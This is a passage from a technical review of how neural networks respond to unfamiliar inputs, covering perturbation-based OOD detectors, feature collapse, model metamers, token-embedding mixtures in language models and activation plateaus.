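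A detector that perturbs only in certain directions would come closer to testing the claim about direction. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes one step within an orthogonal complement subspace of the penultimate-layer features, and reports consistent gains on near out-of-distribution images. Comparing this step with one of equal length outside the subspace, at matched margins, would show whether direction matters. The result might not hold for pixels, because both steps change hidden features.

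### Random noise

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, replace the gradient step with noise. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an image, computes a score such as GEN for each, and records the median and the median absolute deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. It then adds a bonus for stability, but only if the median is high enough for the image to look familiar.

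Their results include instability used alone, which is the closest thing in these papers to a test of whether the response to random noise identifies unfamiliar images. With GEN, the average AUROC was 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. An AUROC below 50% means that familiar images usually had less stable scores than unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is a floor effect. When a network spreads its prediction for an unfamiliar image thinly across many classes, the score is already so low that noise can't lower it much further, whereas a confident score can drop much more.

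On CIFAR-10, the stability bonus lowered FPR95 from 53.8% for the median alone to 45.8%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 (69.5% with and without it) or ImageNet (48.6% with it and 49.0% without). The amount of noise mattered more. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of ROSS with GEN fell from 91.2% with noise of standard deviation 0.025 to 84.7% with 0.1 and 58.8% with 0.25.

Stoica and colleagues accept somewhat worse results on ordinary images because they want a detector that is hard to attack. An attacker can lower the scores of familiar images or raise those of unfamiliar ones, and a detector that always steps in one direction tends to resist only one of these attacks. On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, PRO raised fDBD's AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% against the attack that lowers scores, but reduced it from 30.4% to 28.4% against the attack that raises them. ROSS with fDBD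 reached 57.1% and 58.5% against the same two attacks, respectively. Its 25 forward passes require 25 times the computation of a single pass, but a graphics processor can run the copies as one batch, so they took 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR image, compared with 9.6 for a single pass.

Much weaker noise gave a small gain in Kalita and Singh's experiments on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Their consistency score averages the share of changes that leave the label intact and the stability of the confidence. With all six changes, the score had an AUROC of 84.1% on SVHN, below the 89.0% of the highest probability. With only noise of standard deviation 0.01, it reached 91.0% and beat the highest probability in 39 of 42 runs. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly worse, at 84.6% against 85.3%. They hadn't predicted the SVHN result, so it needs repeating, ideally with matched margins.

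### Adversarial images

Perturbations are more informative when confidence is misleading, as with adversarial images. Blurring or compressing such an image can undo part of the attack. When Kalita and Singh attacked images with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, their consistency score using all six perturbations separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 37.0% for the highest predicted probability.

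An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it. When attacks with changes of up to 4/255 were strongly weighted toward keeping the new prediction stable, the AUROC fell to 9%, meaning attacked images were usually more stable than clean ones. But only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98% without that weighting.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models like CLIP. Its detector measures, among other things, how an image's similarities to a set of text descriptions change when the image is weakly transformed. The detector targets adversarial images, and there appears to be no comparable 2026 test of whether such changes identify OOD inputs to vision-language or language models.

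## Unfamiliar inputs to which networks are insensitive

PRO perturbs an image to lower the network's confidence, and classifies the image as familiar if the confidence stays high. But a network's confidence can stay just as high under such perturbations when it misclassifies the image, or when the input looks nothing like its training data.

### Confident errors

Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity at individual test images as well as on average. For each of four image data sets, they plotted the norm of the probability Jacobian against the loss at 1,000 test images, using five networks that had fitted essentially all their training data. Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

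Softmax saturation explains both findings, because the Jacobian depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the true label. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of $p$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. If all logit gradients have a typical length of $\sqrt M$, Novak and colleagues' approximation for the whole Jacobian is

$$\|J\|_F\approx\frac{\sqrt M}{9}\,(1-p)\sqrt{100p^2+8}.$$

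At $p=0.9$ this is about $0.10\sqrt M$. If the network assigns $p=0$ to the correct class and equal probabilities to the other nine, the norm is $0.31\sqrt M$. If it gives one wrong class a probability of 0.9999, the norm is $0.0001\sqrt M$, the same as for a correct prediction with that confidence. A large norm therefore indicates uncertainty, which often accompanies an error, while a small norm indicates confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct.

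Novak and colleagues suggest using the norm to estimate confidence and to choose which examples to label. Under their approximation, though, the norm is a function of the probabilities, which take much less computation.

### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number, which moves it far from the training data, makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident in its prediction.

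A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions. Each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. A ray from the origin through $x$ therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region, where the logits are $f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. With $v_k$ for row $k$ of $V$, the difference between two logits is

$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_i(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_i)\cdot x+(a_k-a_i).$$

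Along a ray, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ and each other logit grows at a constant rate, so that class's probability tends to 1. The only exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest value, which are a negligible share of all rays unless two rows of $V$ are identical. As the probability tends to 1, the probability Jacobian tends to zero, while the logit Jacobian remains equal to $V$.

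For example, a network with two classes might have a logit difference of $z=a-2b+1$ at each point $(a,b)$ in an outer region of the plane. The gradient of $z$ has length $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. At $(3,1)$, $z=2$, so the winning class has a probability of 0.88 and the slope of that probability is 0.23. Ten times as far out, at $(30,10)$, $z=11$, the probability is 0.99998 and the slope is 0.00004. The probability is about 6,300 times less sensitive there, while the logit difference is exactly as steep. We can't tell from the slope of either the probability or the logit difference that the input has moved away from the data.

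Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling, which ODIN uses, cannot detect these inputs either. GradNorm should do even worse. Its score multiplies feature size by confidence, and both usually grow along the ray, so inputs farther out would score as more familiar.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It also doesn't cover transformers, because attention and layer normalization are not piecewise affine. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

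A network can also be insensitive far from the data without being confident. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from every training point, all the terms vanish and the classes get equal probabilities, as one would want. The probability Jacobian vanishes too, as it does for an overconfident ReLU network, so it can't distinguish the two networks, although their predicted probabilities can.

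Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to be uncertain near noise images. Their method searches the images within 0.3 per pixel of a noise image for the one that gives the highest confidence, then trains the network to be uncertain on it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the FPR95 for house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%, but for CIFAR-100 images only from 71.5% to 71.1%. After training, a search for high-confidence images near noise found an average confidence of only 11%, close to the 10% of an even guess among ten classes. The network's probabilities must therefore change little near noise, so a detector that treated insensitivity alone as a sign of familiarity would wrongly classify noise as familiar, even though the network is correctly uncertain there.

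### Feature collapse

A network can also be insensitive to an unfamiliar input because it ignores whatever makes the input unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones.

In one example, a classifier receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a Gaussian with variance one. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. It responds to $(1, 1{,}000)$ exactly as it does to $(1, 0)$, although no training point resembled $(1, 1{,}000)$. Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ represents and can't be determined from the training labels. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, the network should flag such an abnormal value, but if it is the temperature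 on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it.

This differs from the frozen-weight case, because $x_2$ varies in the training data and the network learns that it doesn't matter.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) show feature collapse in two convolutional networks, LeNet and VGG-16, trained on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. They estimated the density of the digits' features in feature space, then measured that density at the features of clothing images. The densities for digits and clothing overlapped in these networks but were separate in a ResNet-18 with a constraint on its sensitivity. The ResNet-18 also has a different architecture, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the constraint made the difference.

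### Keeping sensitivity above a minimum

To prevent collapse, several methods try to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. If $h$ maps an input to its features, they aim for

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs, with $L_1>0$. A map that satisfies both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from having large effects. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and rules out the very small singular values that training usually produces.

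Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUQ, learns a centre in feature space for each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features are far from every centre. For each class it computes a value $K_c$, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero with distance. The penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|^2-1\Big)^2 ,$$

which pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 from both sides. A one-sided penalty on gradients longer than 1 would accept a constant function, which collapses everything. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the two-sided penalty raised the AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 90.6%, so DUQ without the penalty was worse than no special method. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, the penalty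 barely helped at its best setting and did harm at high strengths.

The penalty doesn't guarantee the lower bound, because it controls the length of only one gradient and leaves the 3,071 perpendicular directions unconstrained for a CIFAR-10 image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative. The penalty also pushes the gradient toward the same length at every training image, which makes the network sensitive at familiar inputs. A detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs by their large gradients, however, needs small gradients at familiar ones.

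SNGP, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, uses the structure of residual networks instead. A residual block computes $x+g(x)$. Spectral normalization scales down the block's weight matrices to limit their largest singular values, so that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input. If $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

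$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The bounds multiply from block to block, so with $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, the distance between features could be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the distance between the inputs. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. The confidence of an ordinary last layer depends instead on distance from the decision boundary.

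Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, uses the same normalization but keeps the ordinary last layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats inputs whose features fall in low-density areas as unfamiliar. The table gives their AUROC results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
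| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of five networks | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble of five networks. SNGP uses the same kind of normalization as DDU, but it was only slightly better than softmax entropy on two of the data sets and slightly worse on the third. How a method uses the features therefore matters at least as much as the constraint on them.

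### What the bounds guarantee

In practice, the lower bound doesn't hold for these networks. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no map to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a network reduces them to 512 features, then every image can be moved in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the features to first order.

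Smith and colleagues use these directions to search for collapsed pairs. Starting from an image, they take a step of length $\varepsilon$ in such a direction, recompute the Jacobian, and step again without turning back. Each step changes the features by order $\varepsilon^2$. A path of length $C$ has $C/\varepsilon$ steps and changes the features by order $C\varepsilon$, so shorter steps make this change arbitrarily small while the final image is just as far from the original.

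Most methods also set $c$ above 1 because this works better, but the inequality then guarantees nothing. Even $c=1$ allows $g(x)=-x$, which erases the input. SNGP also constrains only the convolutions and not batch normalization. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) finds that batch normalization layers in trained ResNets can stretch distances up to about 12-fold.

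Smith and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. A convolutional network shrinks an image by discarding pixels at regular intervals, which destroys fine detail but can preserve coarse patterns. If $c<1$ and two images differ mainly in coarse patterns, a residual block keeps the images apart. This extends to a whole network only if the difference stays mainly coarse at every layer, which they don't prove. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones only in fine texture.

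Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour semantically meaningful distances, because the upper bound suppresses meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound preserves meaningful ones. But with ordinary pixel distance, the same bounds apply to all changes of equal length, whether or not they are meaningful. A photograph shifted by a few pixels can be further from the original than a photograph of something else is. Even new images of familiar kinds are some distance from every training image, so the lower bound pushes their features away from those of the training images too.

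### Later evaluations

If the constraint on sensitivity caused the gains, a stronger constraint should generally give better detection. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found no strong correlation between constraint strength and either OOD detection or the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In their test on rotated MNIST digits, a stronger DUQ penalty was associated with worse estimates (a correlation of −0.83). The clearest positive correlation, 0.76, was for MIR, which trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the network's activations. Postels and colleagues suspect that pixel distance caused the weak results of the distance-based methods.

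On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 83.3%, compared with 78.2% for softmax entropy and only 67.3% for DDU. Features can show that an image is unusual without showing whether the network has misclassified it. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100.

Feature collapse remains an open problem. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still presents it as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty with a single network. There appears to be no 2026 study that isolates the effect of the lower bound in current vision models.

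### Excessive invariance and model metamers

Some pairs of images look completely different to people but produce the same network output. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and co-authors studied this problem, which they called excessive invariance. It is the reverse of adversarial vulnerability, in which the output changes but the image looks the same to a person. The researchers used invertible networks, which keep all the information in the input until the final classification. Such a network can be run backwards on the logits from one image combined with the rest of the final representation from another. The resulting image can look like the second and still have exactly the logits of the first.

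Jenelle Feather and co-authors made similar inputs for ordinary networks. They called them "model metamers", after the vision science term for physically different stimuli that look the same. To make one, they started with noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. Metamers matched at late layers were often unrecognizable to people, although the network classified them like the original image. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize. This result shows only what the search tends to find when it starts from noise, so it doesn't rule out unrecognizable metamers for these networks.

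A metamer whose last-layer features exactly match those of a natural image also has the same logits, feature density and GradNorm score, so a detector that uses only these quantities cannot tell the two apart. The input Jacobian may still differ, because it also depends on the early layers. A network can respond identically to two inputs and still be sensitive to small changes in either one. Comparing the logit Jacobian at metamers and at their originals would show whether sensitivity can distinguish them.

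### When sensitivity can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

Sensitivity is most likely to help identify unfamiliar inputs when they fall near the decision boundary, where predictions are uncertain, and familiar inputs lie well away from it. Blends of images from different classes are an example of such unfamiliar inputs. Ambiguous but familiar images also fall near the boundary, so a large gradient is better evidence of an uncertain prediction than of an unfamiliar input.

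Feature distance, measured from an input's features to those of the training data, is better than sensitivity for detecting unfamiliar inputs far out along a ray. In the outermost linear region, features change at a constant rate along the ray, so unless that rate is zero, they eventually move arbitrarily far from those of the training data. Feature distance fails for collapsed inputs. If the last layers have discarded the difference between an input and the training data, a detector has to use earlier layers or the input itself. For example, it can check whether a separate model of the training images can reconstruct the input.

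## Language models given embeddings that match no token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table and computes everything else from these vectors. GPT-2's table has 50,257 entries. In ordinary training the network receives only vectors from the table, but it can produce an output for any vector with the right number of dimensions. Unlike a photograph, which can be changed slightly and still be a photograph, a token embedding that is changed slightly no longer matches any token.

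Token embeddings are a finite set of points with no tangent directions, so we can't split the Jacobian at a token into tangent and normal parts. One of the three senses of "off the manifold" depends on that split, so it has no clear meaning here. We can still study how the model behaves at points between tokens and at vectors unlike any token.

### Halfway from apples to bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, replaced a noun in a question with a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As they shifted the weight from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether the things were red changed continuously from yes to no. Its answer to whether they were a fruit stayed yes.

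The output of a network made of continuous functions can't jump, so the useful measure is how much of the path the change takes up. Marro and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions per pair. They divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the total range of that probability. On a path of length 1, an even change gives a ratio of 1, and a change confined to a tenth of the path gives 10. The average was 6.2, and the models ranged from 5.0 (Llama 3) to 9.3 (Phi 3). For an S-shaped curve, a ratio of 6.2 means the middle 80% of the change takes up about 18% of the path. The average may overstate the steepness, because the ratio can be large for a question whose answer barely changes.

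The softmax produces some of this steepness. If the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits falls evenly from 6 to −6, the softmax alone gives a ratio of about 3.

For four of the models, the most common colour of the mixed fruit was green somewhere along the path, at least in part for one of them. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models know of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. There is a simpler explanation. If the logits change evenly with the weight $w$, the probability of each answer $y$ is

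$$q_w(y)\;\propto\;q_A(y)^{w}\,q_B(y)^{1-w},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the probabilities for the two pure tokens. Suppose apples give red 70%, green 29% and yellow 1%, and bananas give yellow 70%, green 29% and red 1%. Halfway between them, green rises to 63%, because it is the only answer that both fruits make plausible.

The same formula could explain another of their results. In 21% of the tests, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. They write that simple interpolation can't explain this, which is true if the probabilities are interpolated. But in the example, the logits interpolate perfectly and green's probability still goes outside the range between its end values.

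### Trained models are more step-like than untrained ones

To find out what happens before the softmax, Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, measured the hidden state $h(w)$ that a mixture of two tokens produces. The recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w)=\frac{\big(h(w)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2},$$

which is the position of $h(w)$ along the straight line between the hidden states for the two pure tokens. A model that preserves the mixture has $\alpha(w)=w$. The preservation score is 1 in that case and 0 if $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $w=0.5$. If $\alpha$ is flat, then rises in a straight ramp centred on 0.5, then is flat again, the score equals the share of the path that the ramp takes up.

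| Model | Trained | Same architecture, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

In the largest Qwen model, the hidden state changes about as abruptly as if the whole transition took place within 13% of the path. All eight models in the study scored lower than their untrained counterparts, and larger models generally scored lower than smaller ones. This is good evidence for the location claim in current language models, namely that training makes them flatter around tokens and steeper between them. The measurement doesn't involve the softmax over the vocabulary, so saturation at the output can't explain the result. It ignores movement of the hidden state away from the straight line, so even a score of 1 wouldn't prove that the mixture had been preserved.

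Three-way mixtures behave similarly. Backour built a vector that was half one word and a quarter each of two others, using words with obvious colours such as blood, grass and sky, and asked the model what colour it was. When the red word made up half of the mixture, the average prediction was 99.5% red. If the logits had mixed in the same proportions as the words, each pure word would have had to give its own colour odds of about 25 billion to one over each of the others to produce that result. The layers before the softmax therefore probably caused much of the skew toward red.

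### Tokens that last half a step

Marro and colleagues also gave tokens fractional durations. Attention, the operation that passes information between token positions, averages a value vector $v_k$ from each earlier token, with weights that depend on a score $s_k$. They multiply each weight by a duration $d_k$:

$$y=\frac{\sum_k d_k\,e^{s_k}\,v_k}{\sum_k d_k\,e^{s_k}} .$$

Ordinary text has $d_k=1$ everywhere. They also move the token positions closer together so that the shortened tokens leave no gaps.

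They gave Llama 3 a sentence that repeated "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four tokens, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, with the probabilities shifting gradually from each number to the next. Across 200 counting prompts and all six models, the most likely answer took on 68% of the expected values as the duration varied. It would have taken on 26% if duration made no difference.

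Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that the models treat language as continuous in time. But two copies of a token at half duration contribute $\tfrac12e^{s}v+\tfrac12e^{s}v$, which is what one full copy contributes if we ignore their positions. Four half-length apples therefore affect the attention layer's output much as two ordinary ones would, and the model was trained on plenty of lists with two items. The experiment shows blending between familiar counts. We can learn little from it about unfamiliar embeddings, because every vector in it still matches a token.

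### Reasoning with mixtures

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every possible token, picks one, and feeds its embedding back in. *Soft Thinking* (2025) instead feeds back the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The paper claims that this lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, and reports higher accuracy with shorter outputs and no extra training.

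If trained models are flat around tokens, such a mixture should act like its strongest component. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that it does. The model's next prediction after a mixture nearly always matched its prediction after the most likely token alone, and often differed from its prediction after the second most likely token by as much as the measure allows.

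That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of these mixtures consist almost entirely of one token. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured the entropy of the mixing weights in QwQ-32B, one of the models that Wu and colleagues used. It averaged 0.18 nats, equivalent to a two-way split of about 96 to 4. A vector that is 96% one token will act like that token in almost any network. The same problem affects Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' own finding that replacing a mixture with its top token hardly changes the hidden states.

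In a fairer test, Wu and colleagues set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand, at steps where the two tokens led to different predictions. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a list of likely tokens, then compared the mixture's top ten with the top five for each token alone, so a true blend could have included both lists in full. Overlap with both lists grew over the first two or three layers. In later layers, overlap with the first token's list rose to 100% while overlap with the second's fell.

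The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

| Model | Sampling | Greedy | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
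| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Soft Thinking did worse than sampling on all three models, contrary to the original paper's claim. With random noise added to the mixing weights, it beat sampling by at most 1.1 points. Wu and colleagues tried several noise settings, apparently on these same benchmarks, so this advantage may not be real.

### Why feedback destroys mixtures

A model that blended perfectly would still lose the mixture over several steps, as Backour shows with a short derivation. Let two tokens have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and let $u=2w-1$, so that $u=0$ is an even mixture and $u=\pm1$ is a pure token. Suppose the logits mix evenly. After one step of softmax and feedback,

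$$u_{t+1}=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{b_t+L_t\,u_t}{2}\Big).$$

Here $L_t$ is half the difference between the two tokens' log-odds for what comes next, and $b_t$ is their average log-odds. When $b_t$ is zero, the slope of this map at an even mixture is $L_t/2$, so small imbalances grow if $L_t>2$ and shrink if $L_t<2$.

After five steps with $L=4$, a 55/45 mixture becomes 97/3, so the minority token is nearly lost. After five steps with $L=1$, a 70/30 mixture becomes 50.6/49.4 and a 30/70 mixture becomes 49.4/50.6, so almost no information remains about which token was ahead. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, the measured $L_t$ was mostly above 2 and $b_t$ was much smaller, so these models amplify the difference between the two weights. Dividing the logits by a high enough temperature brings $L_t$ below 2, but the difference then shrinks at each step until the mixture no longer shows which token was ahead.

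Training can change what a model does with vectors between tokens. Coconut, a 2024 method, trains a model to reason by feeding its last hidden state back as its next input. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on puzzles that require following a chain of relations. When they fine-tuned existing models, removing the continuous steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models had learned to answer without them. A two-layer model trained from scratch got 94.5% with the continuous steps and 13.8% without them, and its hidden states showed signs of representing several candidate next steps at once. As with mixup in image classifiers, a network may blend inputs if its training includes the points between them, but the model trained from scratch was tiny, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens.

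### Soft prompts

In prompt tuning, researchers place a few vectors before the input text and adjust them by gradient descent until the model does a task well, without changing its weights. The resulting vectors, called a soft prompt, usually match no tokens. Replacing each vector with the nearest token translates the prompt into text, but *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) notes that this text looks irrelevant to the task, and that different random starting points lead to different prompts. The paper proposes the stronger hypothesis that, for any text of a given length, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest tokens and performs the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt.

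The output can't be constant throughout the region closer to one token than to any other, or a soft prompt would behave exactly like its nearest tokens. The interpolation experiments found flat regions around tokens, but each followed a single line from one token to another, whereas gradient descent searches every direction. In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 adjustable numbers. A network can be flat along nearly all of the lines between tokens and still have steep directions that an optimizer will find, just as image classifiers tolerate random noise but not adversarial perturbations.

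A soft prompt vector may also be far from even its nearest token. Suppose token embeddings have length 1 and the vector has length 10, with cosines to the tokens ranging from −0.05 to 0.05. Its distance is then 10.0 to the closest token and 10.1 to the farthest, so interpreting it as the closest token tells us almost nothing.

### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

A weighted average of points on a manifold is in the manifold's convex hull but may not be on the manifold. For example, the centre of a circle is a weighted average of points on the circle but isn't on it. Wu and colleagues confuse the two when they write that a mixture of token embeddings stays within the manifold of the model's inputs because it is a weighted average of those embeddings. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with mixtures, is more careful and notes that not every point in the hull is equally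 accessible to the model.

Token embeddings may not lie on a manifold at all. Some smooth surface passes through any finite set of points, so we can test whether they do only if we treat the vocabulary as a random sample from a larger set of possible tokens. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) make that assumption in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. For each token, they count the others within a radius $r$ and plot the logarithm of the count against $\log r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the count grows as $r^d$ for small $r$, so the plot is a straight line with slope $d$.

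A second test uses a looser model, a fibre bundle, in which each point has "signal" dimensions that matter at large scales and "noise" dimensions that matter only at small ones. A thin strip, for example, looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Under this model, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. A statistically significant rise at a token is therefore grounds for rejecting both the fibre bundle and the manifold there.

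| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four sets of embeddings is a manifold. Some of the tokens where the manifold structure fails, such as "monitor" and "affect", have several meanings, which fits the idea that a word with two senses lies where two surfaces meet.

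The statistical evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At a significance level of 0.001, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about 0.1% of the tokens in each model. Chance alone would produce nearly that many rejections without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues say they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value among 50,257 tests to be below $2\times10^{-8}$, yet they list rejected tokens with p-values up to 0.00099. The result is strong if those p-values are already corrected. Otherwise, only one token in the four models meets the threshold for rejection, Llemma's "clojure", the name of a programming language.

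The dimension estimates are another reason for caution. For Llemma, the estimated number of noise dimensions exceeds a million, although its embeddings have only 4,096 coordinates. An estimate this high can arise when most tokens are nearly the same distance apart, because the number of tokens within a given radius then rises steeply over a narrow range of radii. The assumption of random sampling is also doubtful, because an algorithm chooses the vocabulary to compress text efficiently.

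Robinson and colleagues predict that a model's output will vary more when a prompt contains one of the rejected tokens, but they leave the experiment to future work. A direct test would be to displace the embeddings of rejected and ordinary tokens slightly and compare how far the logits move.

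## Language models given activations that no text produces

A token's embedding vector is the same in every text, but the model combines it with information from the preceding text as it processes the token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The value of this vector at a given layer is an activation. A natural activation is one that the model produces when it reads real text.

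Researchers often replace a natural activation with a vector that no text would produce, to learn what the model uses the activation for or to change the model's behaviour. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the later layers respond to such vectors.

### Perturbing one activation

The basic experiment runs the model on a text and records the activation $a$ at the last token, usually in an early layer. It then runs the model again with a perturbed activation in place of $a$ and measures how much the later layers change. To keep the length of the activation constant, one rotates it by an angle $\alpha$ towards a chosen direction $d$:

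$$a(\alpha)=\cos\alpha\;a+\sin\alpha\;\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. At 90° nothing of the original activation is left except its length, and at 180° it has become $-a$.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated natural activations of the smallest version of GPT-2 in random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until about 40°, which is a large perturbation because it moves the activation by $2\sin20^\circ=0.68$ times its length. They called the region around a natural activation where the probabilities barely change an activation plateau. When they started instead from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

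They measured the change in the probabilities with the KL divergence, which can exaggerate a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that the KL divergence gives a step-like curve even for a straight-line perturbation just before the logits, where no layers are left to correct it. They therefore measured the distance between activations in the last layer instead. The plateaus still appeared, but as a gentle slope followed by a steep one.

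### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the experiment to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, they moved the activation just after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. In trained models, the final activation typically changed little near either end and quickly in between, whereas in models with random weights it changed almost evenly along the whole path. The transition became sharper with more training and in larger models.

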